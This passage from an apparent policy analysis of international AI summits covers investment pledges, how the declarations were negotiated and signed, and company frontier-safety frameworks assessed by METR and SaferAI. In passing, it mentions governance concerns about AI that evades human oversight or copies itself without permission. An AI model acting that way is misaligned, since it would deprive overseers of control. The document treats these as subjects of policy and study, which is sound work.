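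New French public money is hard to identify in the Paris announcements. Business France's *Make France an AI Powerhouse* (2025), the government's brochure for the summit, describes €1.5 billion of state spending on AI from 2018 to 2022 and another €1 billion since, through the investment plan France 2030. It then outlines a third phase without giving an amount. RAND's *At the Paris AI Summit, Europe Charts Its Course* (2025) attributes the whole €2.5 billion to France 2030, but the brochure's breakdown suggests that most of it came from the earlier phase. The government announced a clearly new sum, a further €655 million, in June 2026, sixteen months after the summit, according to a written question by the member of parliament Antoine Valentin (Valentin, in *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*).

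### What was new in the €200 billion

Von der Leyen's figure of €200 billion was the largest of the summit. In her speech, she started with the €150 billion from the EU AI Champions Initiative and said that the EU could "top up by EUR 50 billion".

The business group, led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, had announced the €150 billion the day before, and the money was not the Commission's. Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025) attributed the plan to 20 corporations, firms and start-ups, while Fortune described more than 60 European companies and a sum "earmarked" by international investors. The first count may cover the investors providing the money, and the second the companies that publicly supported the initiative. The money also seems to have been conditional. Nordic Life Science's *60+ European companies launch the ‘EU AI Champions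 Initiative’* introduces the €150 billion with a sentence about what Europe must first create.

The Commission said that its initial funding for the remaining €50 billion would come from existing EU programmes, including Horizon Europe, which funds research, and Digital Europe. Member states could add money from their cohesion funds, which the EU already gives them for regional development. The EU's share would also take on some of the risk to attract other investors, so even the €50 billion was not a promise of that much public spending.

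The Commission identified no new money from the EU budget that day. The new parts were a plan for four "gigafactories", very large computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and a €20 billion fund to pay for them. The €10 billion for the smaller AI factories came from an earlier programme. Moving money between programmes still matters, since it leaves less for something else, but it is much less significant than €200 billion of new investment.

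Months later, the writer Mark Halper tried to find out where the money would come from. According to *Can EU’s €200B ‘InvestAI’ Initiative Close Europe’s AI Gap* in Communications of the ACM, EU officials declined several requests to discuss progress, and a spokeswoman for the business group said only that investors "stand ready to activate €150 billion".

The French and European totals can't safely be added together either, because a data centre in France is also an AI investment in Europe and may be counted in both.

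### What became of the French pledges

By June 2026, the French pledges had a mixed record. Fluidstack had abandoned its €10 billion supercomputer, Bloomberg reported. But the planned capacity of the Emirati campus had doubled to 3 gigawatts, and Brookfield had raised its pledge from €20 billion to €30 billion, according to Euronext.

SoftBank, a Japanese investor that was not on the Paris list, had also agreed to invest up to €75 billion in French projects. It planned 5 gigawatts of data centres, with a first stage of €45 billion by 2031. Bloomberg questioned whether SoftBank could finance this along with its other commitments.

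These plans cast some doubt on the promise in Macron's slogan. France exported about 89 terawatt-hours more electricity than it imported in 2024. The Emirati and SoftBank sites, running constantly at their full 8 gigawatts, would use about 70 terawatt-hours a year, or nearly four-fifths of that surplus. France could still supply them, especially if it builds new reactors, but much less electricity would be left for other new users.

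The record shows that the Paris pledges were more than publicity, but the summit's part in them is less clear. Cheap, low-carbon power and quick permits most likely drew Brookfield and SoftBank, and France would have had those without a summit. The summit gave Macron a deadline for collecting the pledges and an occasion to present them as a single total, which he compared with recent American announcements and described as "at the right scale".

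### Current AI

The summit also produced Current AI, a foundation that funds "public interest" AI, meaning projects that serve the public and might not attract commercial investors. Governments, philanthropic organisations and technology companies launched it on 11 February, according to an Élysée announcement listed in the *Brief of Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* by SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre. RAND put the pledges at €400 million by that date.

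Von der Leyen supported the foundation as a way to make AI useful to partners in the Global South. It is probably a better example of what a summit can add than the data centres, because a fund backed by several governments needs their agreement, while an investor can build in France without it. But the foundation's €400 million is less than 0.5% of the €109 billion that Macron announced for France. Countries endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI in Paris, but most of the money was for computing capacity in a rich country.

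### India's message in New Delhi

Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the New Delhi summit a year later. In Paris, Macron had said that he and Modi wanted to work with both American and Chinese companies, "whatever the geopolitics will be". *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reported that India presented itself in New Delhi as a counterweight to the United States and China, and described a shift in focus from theoretical dangers to spreading AI's benefits.

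This message had at least two audiences. India was offering other developing countries a representative for governments that would mostly use AI built elsewhere. The government could also show its own public, hundreds of thousands of whom visited the exhibition, that world leaders and the heads of AI companies had come to New Delhi.

France had reasons to encourage the idea. Bloomberg describes closer technological ties with India as a central part of Macron's strategy to depend less on the United States and China. The two countries' leaders also planned another AI gathering in Nice just before the G7 summit of June 2026. The strategy has limits for both countries. Data centres in France will probably run on American chips and cloud services, and even French intelligence uses software from the American company Palantir.

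### The American offer

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, led the American delegation. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the other senior members as Jacob Helberg from the State Department, William Kimmitt from the Commerce Department and Sergio Gor, an ambassador. The choice of delegates suggests that trade was high on the agenda.

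*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), the official text of the speech, centres on "sovereignty". Many governments use the word to mean not depending on foreign technology. Kratsios defined it as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people", and said of American data centres, "They build it; it's yours." He argued that no country could build everything itself because the AI "stack" (the chips, data centres, models and applications that make up a working system) is too complex. A country that waited until it could would fall behind, he said, so it should buy the best parts now, mostly from American companies, and let its own firms develop alongside them.

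He announced four kinds of support for this:

- The National Champions Initiative would include partner countries' leading AI companies in the packages of technology that the United States exports.
- A Tech Prosperity Corps, within the Peace Corps, would send technically skilled volunteers to help partner countries use AI in public services.
- Several American agencies and a new fund at the World Bank would help countries pay for AI.
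- NIST would help industry develop standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Neither the speech nor the press release gives an amount for any of these, and they differ somewhat on who will provide the financing. Both list the World Bank fund, the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation. Kratsios also mentioned the Trade and Development Agency and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, while the release instead lists the State Department and the Small Business Administration. Each list may simply be incomplete, but the financing plans were clearly less settled than the message.

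Kratsios said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. This was the largest company figure in the speech, and he used it to show how far ahead the United States was, not as a pledge to India or any other country.

A weakness in Kratsios's definition of sovereignty is that a country can own its data centre and keep its data at home but still depend on Washington for the next generation of chips. His own speech shows this dependence, because he praised President Trump for repealing the previous administration's "diffusion framework", export rules that had put India in what he called a "supposed second tier". One American administration had restricted India's access to AI technology, and the next had lifted the restriction. Kratsios would presumably reply that every alternative is worse, and he may be right for a country that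 needs AI services soon.

### How the American message changed

Kratsios presented his speech as a continuation of Vance's, which he said had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", an accurate summary of Vance's opening. He repeated Vance's claims that American AI was the "gold standard" and that policies focused on safety protect established companies. He added that such policies shut developing countries out of the AI economy, an argument better suited to New Delhi than to Paris.

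The AI spending figures cited by American officials rose sharply between the two summits. Vance cited an estimate of about $700 billion for AI spending in 2028, with over half of it in the United States. One year later, Kratsios gave almost the same figure for four American companies in 2026 alone. The two figures may not cover exactly the same spending, but the later one made it easier to argue that other countries should buy American AI.

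In Paris, Vance spent much of his time telling Europeans to stop regulating American companies. In New Delhi, Kratsios spoke mainly to governments that might become customers, and offered them financing, volunteers and a place for their own firms. He said less about censorship and workers, which had been main points in Paris. He referred to China briefly and indirectly, mentioning "backdoor risk" in equipment and saying that American companies recognised their own innovations in rivals' supposed breakthroughs.

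Kratsios was somewhat more supportive of domestic AI regulation than Vance, and less supportive of international rules. He said that policies protecting the public interest were "necessary to earn the public's trust in AI", and favoured separate rules for each sector. Vance had asked for better international regimes, but Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He accused the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", and doubted that the summits' new names were much more than cosmetic.

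Even so, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration after refusing to sign the Paris statement. Brookings took this as a sign that the US government might support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global institutions. The two positions are broadly compatible, because a voluntary text places few demands on an exporting country, and refusing to endorse one could displease its customers.

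### Diplomacy or a trade fair

Governments promoted investment and exports so heavily at the summits that the events can look like trade fairs. Macron told investors that the purpose of his summit was to attract their money, although France already had the Choose France summit for that. Kratsios brought an export programme to New Delhi. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, told Bloomberg that the Paris summit had "fundamentally changed the conversation in Europe". He meant this as praise, but a critic might ask why a company that governments were considering regulating was so pleased.

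The main worry is that a host seeking investment will hesitate to press the investors. Events after Paris give this some support. Before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, the EU AI Champions Initiative published an open letter asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The leaders of Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral were among those who signed. The letter contains no threat to withdraw the €150 billion, and companies would have lobbied against the Act without any summit. But von der Leyen had relied on the group's figure for three-quarters of the total she announced, which probably made its requests harder to ignore.

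The reply to the trade-fair criticism is that most of the attending countries came for investment and access. Very few countries have a company that builds frontier AI, and the others have practical problems to solve first. Kratsios warned that developing countries were falling behind and said they lacked financing and technical skill. He was making a sales pitch, but the problems are real, and India had built its summit around a similar concern. Most guests would have had little reason to attend a meeting that discussed only the dangers of models they could not afford to use.

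This argument is a good defence of the subject but a weaker defence of the deals. The big commitments in Paris went to France, which had plenty of other ways to attract investors. The countries with the greatest need got a share in a €400 million foundation in Paris, and in New Delhi the Americans offered them programmes with no published budgets. If access is the reason for holding the summits, hosts could start by asking every government that announces a programme to state its budget, how much of the money is new, and which countries will receive it.

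## How a summit declaration is negotiated, signed or refused

A summit declaration takes longer to write than a leader's speech, because every government that endorses it has to accept the whole text. The host writes a first draft and sends it to the other governments for comment, then revises it and sends it round again. Diplomats usually put square brackets around disputed wording and resolve what they can. Sherpas or ministers then settle the hardest disputes, often by trading one phrase for another, and the host publishes the result.

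Most of the negotiation over a summit declaration happens in private. The European Union is a partial exception, because the European Commission negotiates for the EU but needs the member states' approval before it can endorse even a non-binding text. The approval documents include dates and late drafts for the Paris and New Delhi summits.

### The drafts that went through Brussels

The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the timetable for Paris. On 19 November 2024 the Commission told member states that it planned to endorse the summit's statements, and on 2 December ministers authorised it to negotiate. National officials discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and sent written comments. On 4 February, six days before the summit opened, the Commission submitted a final version that took account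 of those comments.

The member states then voted in writing. Voting closed on the evening of 6 February with every government in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Italy supported the text but attached a statement reserving the right to decide later whether to join the new organisation it described, the summit's platform for public-interest AI, because it did not yet have enough details.

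The version of the Élysée statement sent to delegations on 7 February is nearly identical to the published one and has no brackets around disputed wording. One of the few sentences that changed afterwards was about "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". So the leaders who came to Paris could decide whether to sign, but had little chance to change the text. The EU's members had approved a specific version, and would probably have had to approve it again after a major rewrite on the first day of the summit.

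According to Digital India, India started with seven working groups, one for each of its themes, which met between October 2025 and January 2026. Indians chaired all seven, and six also had co-chairs from other countries, including Brazil, Japan, Kenya and Switzerland. The EU's procedure was much shorter than it had been for Paris. It began on 15 January with a Council of the European Union document, *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), and five weeks later the Commission announced that the EU would endorse the declaration.

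Officials in Brussels received a "revised" draft of the declaration on 10 February (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). Three days later they received the same text for approval (Council of the European Union, *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union*, 2026). The declaration India published differs from both only in corrections to the English, such as "complementarity" for "complimentarily".

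Nolan reported that the declaration was widely expected on Friday 20 February but did not come out until late on Saturday. Its substance had not changed for eleven days, so India was probably waiting for endorsements.

### Why the wording is so general

A summit host can publish a declaration without the countries that object to it, whereas under a strict consensus rule one objection can block the text. But the host wants the most important governments to sign, so any of them can get a phrase softened by threatening to refuse. The other governments have little reason to resist, because losing one phrase rarely matters much to them. After several rounds of this, the text is mostly wording that nobody minded.

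Clifford's explanation that Britain had to keep the Bletchley text "relatively high-level" fits this pattern. The UK Government version uses "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times, including in the passage on frontier AI, where the countries resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They promised to understand the risks but could still decide whether to act on them. They also agreed to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which governments could accept whether they were writing an AI law or avoiding one.

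The choice of words also matters. In the Paris statement, governments "note" the voluntary commitments companies made at earlier summits. eTrade for all described this wording as a diplomatic nuance just short of ignoring the commitments. It also saw France's choice of the title "statement" instead of "declaration" as a sign of reduced ambition.

In the New Delhi declaration, governments "take note of" seven initiatives or documents, including a charter on access to AI resources. This wording let them acknowledge the seven without agreeing to join or pay for them. The EU seems to have needed that distinction. During the summit week, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *How India's AI summit prompted EU unease over new governance structures* that EU officials thought India's proposed bodies largely duplicated the UN's and were uneasy about commitments implied in the draft. The EU was expected to sign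 anyway, but not to back the bodies. The wording may have been softened for the EU, though it was already in the draft of 10 February and earlier versions are not public.

### What a host does when agreement fails

By accepting fewer signatories, France kept the Paris statement's references to the UN and to sustainability. But it published the statement without the signatures of Britain or the United States, which has authority over most of the leading AI companies.

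A host can also issue a text in its own name. Britain used its chair's summary for ideas that were too ambitious for the declaration. It records proposals for legal rules and proof of safety, as well as discussions of testing models early in their training and fitting an "infallible off-switch" to AI used in critical infrastructure. This put the ideas on record for later summits without any government having to defend them at home.

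Abhishek Singh, the Indian official who helped prepare the New Delhi summit, and the French diplomat Henri Verdier chaired a working group on AI governance made up of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The group met for seven months to look for points of consensus and map the field. The co-chairs' report, *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, could be more detailed than a summit declaration because a hundred countries did not have to approve it.

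South Korea and Britain divided the outcome of the Seoul summit into a leaders' declaration, with an annex on safety science, and a ministers' statement that more countries endorsed. Britain had already used separate texts at Bletchley, where it kept the agreement on testing models out of the declaration. Separate texts let close allies commit to more without asking everyone else to follow, but they leave other governments with less to sign.

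### The four texts compared

The Seoul column combines the leaders' and ministers' texts.

| Subject | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe risks", including weapons and AI that evades human oversight | No mention | No mention; "potential security aspects" |
| Testing | Developers bear a strong responsibility for safety, including through testing | Support for AI safety institutes and outside evaluations | Companies' earlier commitments "noted" | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
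| Inclusion | Help for developing countries to build AI capacity | One of three goals, with safety and innovation | Reducing digital divides is the first of six priorities | Affordable access to AI runs through the text |
| Environment | AI as a tool for clean energy and climate | AI's own energy and resource use | An observatory on AI's energy impact | Energy efficiency, partly to make AI affordable |
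| United Nations | Only its development goals | General Assembly resolution and other UN work | Support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel | No mention |
| Follow-up | Another meeting in 2024 and a research network | Proposals on risk thresholds before Paris | A list of events run by others | "continued cooperation", with no date |

The declarations changed most between Seoul and Paris. The Seoul ministers described extreme risks in more detail than the governments at Bletchley had. In the texts reproduced by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the ministers mention models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could copy themselves without human permission. They also planned to identify thresholds, meaning levels of risk that would be severe without safeguards. The Paris statement, nine months later, mentioned neither these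 dangers nor the thresholds.

The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* somewhat overstated the Seoul plan by announcing that nations had "signed up to developing proposals". The ministers had only expressed an "ambition" to develop proposals for consideration before the Paris summit, so a government that produced none would not have broken even a political promise.

Summit texts have treated the environment inconsistently. In Seoul, ministers encouraged developers to consider their energy use and praised work on low-power chips. Later, in Paris, governments claimed to have discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time", though they did add a specific project, the observatory with the International Energy Agency. In New Delhi, governments recognised AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, but their declaration does not use the words "environment"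 or "climate".

Inclusion went from a supporting subject to the main one, and the vocabulary changed. India's working groups included "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment". In the declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the corresponding headings are "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment", and the words "safety" and "inclusive" do not appear. No public document shows who asked for these changes, but they removed two words that the Trump administration was likely to dislike.

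### Who signed each text

The official list for Bletchley has 28 countries and the EU. All the G7 members are on it, along with China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia.

At Seoul, the seven G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU supported the leaders' declaration. Clifford had named the same countries as Britain's partners in the Bletchley testing agreement, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). The 27 countries that supported the ministers' statement were nearly the Bletchley group, without Brazil, China and Ireland but with Mexico and New Zealand added.

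The official list of signatories to the Seoul ministers' statement doesn't include China. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrote that Chinese representatives signed it, but the official list is better evidence. CSIS says China didn't sign the leaders' declaration because it wasn't invited to that session, but neither CSIS nor the published ministers' statement explains China's absence from the second text. One possible reason is that the ministers' statement went further than the Bletchley declaration, with promises on outside evaluations and cooperation between safety institutes. China may also have seen little benefit in signing the lesser of the two texts after being excluded from the leaders' meeting.

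In Paris, 58 countries, including China and India, signed the declaration, as did the EU and the African Union, according to ThePrint. The United States and Britain did not sign, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in an account published by RUSI that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused.

New Delhi had the longest list of signatories, at 90 countries. They include the United States, Britain and China, as well as adversaries such as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. The 27 EU members all signed and make up nearly a third of the list. Two of the 28 Bletchley countries, Nigeria and Türkiye, are absent, although Nigeria had co-chaired one of India's working groups.

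The list also grew after the summit closed, when Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). A government that joins at that stage accepts the text as it is, so its endorsement shows that it supports the declaration, not that it influenced the wording.

The United States and China both endorsed the main text at Bletchley and New Delhi, but at Seoul and Paris at least one of them did not. The Bletchley text was about dangers that both governments could describe in general terms, and the New Delhi text was about benefits that neither had much reason to oppose. They have not yet both endorsed a summit text as specific as the Seoul ministers' statement.

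### Negotiating abroad and at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a "two-level game", in which a negotiator bargains with foreign governments while also having to satisfy people at home, such as legislators, ministries, party supporters and interest groups. He called the set of agreements that would gain enough domestic support a "win-set". A deal is possible only if it falls within every side's win-set. A small win-set can be an advantage, because the negotiator can truthfully say that the country would reject further concessions, but it also makes failure more likely.

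Putnam's main example was the 1978 Bonn summit of seven leaders. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. In each government, some officials already wanted the policy and used foreign pressure to help get it adopted. A summit can therefore change policy by strengthening one side of a domestic argument, even if nobody changes their mind.

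Putnam's theory needs some adjustment for AI summits because their declarations bind nobody and so need no vote in Congress or Parliament. Approval at home depends mostly on whether signing would anger people the government relies on. The EU is closer to Putnam's original case because its negotiator has to win a vote.

For example, when the EU endorsed the declaration in New Delhi, the Commission wanted to avoid tensions with India, which Bertuzzi called a key trade partner. It also needed support from 27 governments, and EU officials did not want new bodies that duplicated the UN's. Signing avoided the tensions that a refusal would have caused, and the text only took note of most of the initiatives, so the EU did not have to back them. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the decision as part of a stronger partnership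 with India.

The United States faced a harder choice in Paris, where Vance used his speech to attack regulation. The French text had "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title, supported a larger UN role and listed "avoiding market concentration" among its priorities. Signing it would have been awkward for a government that opposed diversity programmes and wanted American companies to lead the market. France could not easily remove all this from a text that the EU had approved, and its co-chair India wanted a summit that served developing countries. There was probably no text that both sides could have accepted at home. The United States also lost little by refusing, because the declaration contained nothing it needed.

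This explanation is partly guesswork, because the US government seems never to have published a reason for refusing the statement itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported wide speculation that it objected to the language on diversity and inclusivity. eTrade for all suspected that it objected to the focus on the public good and the UN.

### The leak and the British refusal

Delegates were already discussing a leaked draft declaration on the first morning in Paris. Ó hÉigeartaigh called it "vague" and "fluffy", with no firm commitments and only a passing reference to Bletchley's aims. The leak was unsurprising because the text had circulated among EU governments for weeks. But it came after most of the negotiating was over, so critics could embarrass the hosts but had little chance of improving the text.

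Later that day, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, The Times reported that the United States had set three conditions for the statement's wording. It was not to mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. This is press reporting, not an official American position. The statement does omit existential risk, but it mentions the environment and refers several times to UN work. If the report was right, France met one of the three conditions, and may have done so for its own reasons, since a speaker at the opening had dismissed existential risk as science fiction.

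A threat not to sign a declaration works best when the host needs the signature more than the disputed wording. France seems to have decided that it needed the wording more. The alternative was a statement that gave the UN no role, at a summit where many of the guests were developing countries. The UN is the main forum where those countries have a vote.

Britain said it did not sign because the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with "harder questions around national security". Both complaints have some merit. The governance paragraph mostly lists subjects and refers to the UN, and the passage on safety refers back to earlier summits. The statement's restriction to civil uses of AI can't have been the main problem, because previous summits took the same approach, according to the footnote that sets out the restriction. Britain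 was more likely thinking of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which had been prominent at Bletchley.

eTrade for all connected the refusal to Britain's investment in AI safety as a diplomatic specialism, which the Paris agenda had pushed aside. That is plausible, and it would make the refusal a protest by the founder of the series against what the series had become.

A year after refusing to sign the Paris statement, Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which has less about governance and only one paragraph on security. By the standard it applied in Paris, Britain should have refused again. It could have had good reasons to sign, including its relations with India and a thinner text with less to object to. But Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, so a wish to stay close to Washington probably played some part, though the timing alone can't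 show how much.

The American change of position is easier to explain, because the administration and its supporters were the same in 2026 but the text was different. India's declaration did not mention the UN, left out the words "safety" and "inclusive" and described nearly every initiative as voluntary. It also recognised "industry-led voluntary measures" on security, which suited a government that opposed regulation. India got the United States to sign by dropping most of what governments had earlier negotiated on risk.

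### What a signature is worth

When Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked Clifford whether the Bletchley Declaration was binding, he described it as "the sense of the countries". He said it was not a treaty and created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement, which is legally correct. The declaration signed at New Delhi cannot require much of its signatories either, because Russia and Ukraine could both endorse it without changing any policy.

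A refusal to sign can reveal more than a signature. A government may sign because it agrees with the text, wants to please the host or does not care, but one that refuses has decided that its objections are worth some diplomatic awkwardness. Other countries learned more from the American refusal in Paris, which showed how US policy had changed, than they would have from a signature indicating continuity.

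The best argument for declarations is that they give later negotiators a starting point. Clifford told MPs that Bletchley had produced the first shared statement on what frontier AI was, after a contentious discussion. He also saw the next two summits as chances for governments to check whether they were living up to it. His colleague Emran Mian said that Britain had "set a lot of the tram lines" by hosting first.

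At Seoul, the leaders wrote that they were "building on" Bletchley, and the ministers used the term "frontier AI" throughout without having to argue again about its meaning. The annex on safety science referred to the Bletchley testing session and announced a shared ambition to create an international network. Because officials had agreed on basic terms in the autumn of 2023, they could work on thresholds and evaluations in the spring of 2024.

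Later declarations, however, kept little of the language agreed at earlier summits. In Paris, governments praised Bletchley and Seoul in one sentence and carried forward few of the details. The New Delhi text mentions none of the earlier summits. The standard description of good AI also changed, from "safe, secure and trustworthy" in Seoul and Paris to "secure, trustworthy and robust" in New Delhi. Reusing agreed language saves negotiators time, but a host can choose to start again.

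Of the 27 countries that endorsed the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds, 25 also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, including Switzerland. As host of the Geneva summit, Switzerland could put the Seoul passage into its first draft and ask those governments whether they still agree with it. The United States, which endorsed the passage under Biden, would probably be the hardest to persuade.

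## Company pledges and the laws that followed

At the Bletchley summit, nine developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. At the Seoul summit, sixteen each agreed to publish a safety framework, which is a company's written policy for identifying severe risks from its models and deciding what to do about them. The EU and three American states have since included such frameworks in their rules.

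### The Bletchley testing agreement

Sunak announced the testing agreement at the end of the Bletchley summit. Nine companies joined it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The other parties were the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU.

Clifford gave the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee two reasons why companies should not do this testing alone. First, they do not know enough about the most serious cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. Second, they would be in more of a hurry than before. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no significant competitor, but a company with rivals close behind would lose sales during each month of testing.

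The published text is weaker than the announcement. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants agreed that developers have a responsibility to test their own models, and governments recognised "their increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations take place. Most of the specific plans were for governments to invest in public testing, work on shared methods and exchange results. No company promises in the text to hand over a model. The text sets no minimum time for testing and does not require a company to hold back a model that does badly.

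The UK government described the agreement more strongly in the chair's summary, writing that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next models before release. The readout in the UK Parliament's records falls in between, with companies agreeing to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing". Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed in the day-two statement to provide access, which is a generous reading of it. The companies may well have promised more in person, but later officials could hold them only to what was written down.

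It was also unclear how much of the November agreement was new. Perrigo pointed out in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised Britain access in June, and that Sunak did not explain how the November agreement differed. It may have added little for those three companies except the involvement of more governments, but it was probably a real step for the other six.

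Sunak also did not say whether governments would receive the models' weights, which Clifford's team had not requested. Clifford told MPs that testing a model in its public form would mean chatting with it if it was a chatbot, retraining it on new data if customers could do so, and having the full model if the developer planned to release it openly. This is a sensible way to look for misuse by customers, but it is less useful for finding out what a thief could do with stolen weights.

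In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The access contracts, which Clifford had called hugely complex, may have caused some of the delay. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

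### The Seoul commitments

At Seoul, Britain and South Korea asked companies to publish a document, a pledge that outsiders could check more easily than a pledge to give testers access to unreleased models. Only the company and the testers know whether that access has been given.

The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. This was a wider group than at Bletchley, with companies from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an online archive copy, they promised to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. They also promised to:

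- assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and explain how they had chosen them;
- describe how they would keep risks below the thresholds, including how they would protect unreleased weights;
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

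The last promise is the strongest that companies have made at any of the summits. But each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate". Companies could also withhold commercially sensitive details, and they could change their approach if they publicly explained why.

The Paris deadline was meant to put pressure on companies. It was public, and no company could move it. Executives who went to Paris would meet the ministers who had announced the pledge and competitors who had signed it. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that the company looked forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" in France. A deadline can also help staff who want their company to finish a policy. Velasco and colleagues wrote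 that the summits had strengthened companies' internal safety teams.

In November 2024 the British AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, held a conference where companies gave detailed updates on their frameworks. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Claire Dennis, Ben Clifford and colleagues, proposed making later summits the main place for tracking the pledges, with companies reporting their progress at each one.

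That kind of pressure depends on the next host asking the question. France had its own priorities, and in the Paris statement governments only "noted" the earlier commitments. Still, the approaching summit seems to have had some effect. Four more companies eventually joined the pledge: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that Britain added new signatories to the official list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

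### What the companies published

Soon after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met the pledge. This is consistent with the ITU's later statement that six had fully met it, which may come from the same tracker.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, some of them late. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research group that tests advanced models, names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are partial cases. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both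 as failures, for a total of eight.

None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework. However, seventeen Chinese developers made a separate set of voluntary commitments in 2024, including a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). They may have preferred to make a pledge at home rather than to Britain and South Korea.

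*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research group SaferAI, is the most detailed assessment of the twelve published frameworks. It scores each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers divided the criteria between them for the first scoring, and two more reviewed all the results.

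Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. No company committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and most did not mention a dedicated risk executive. Holding a young industry to the demanding standard of nuclear power only partly explains the low scores, because a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

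Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies had written in their frameworks, so a company might do more or less than its document describes. The rankings also depend on the method. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but far lower in another group's assessment based on a broader range of evidence. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The results are therefore more useful for judging the industry as a whole than for choosing between companies.

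A simpler test is whether the frameworks contain what the companies promised at Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six companies included all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The test does not measure how strict the thresholds are, yet fewer than a third of the twenty signatories passed it.

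Cohere, a Canadian developer, published a framework but came last in the SaferAI assessment, with 8%. The framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, but METR found no capability thresholds in it and no conditions for halting a model. Cohere explained in the framework that it left out radiological and nuclear risks, and AI systems that act or copy themselves autonomously, because it considered studies of their likelihood "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". At Seoul, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had similarly wanted to give priority to the risks "most likely to create problems".

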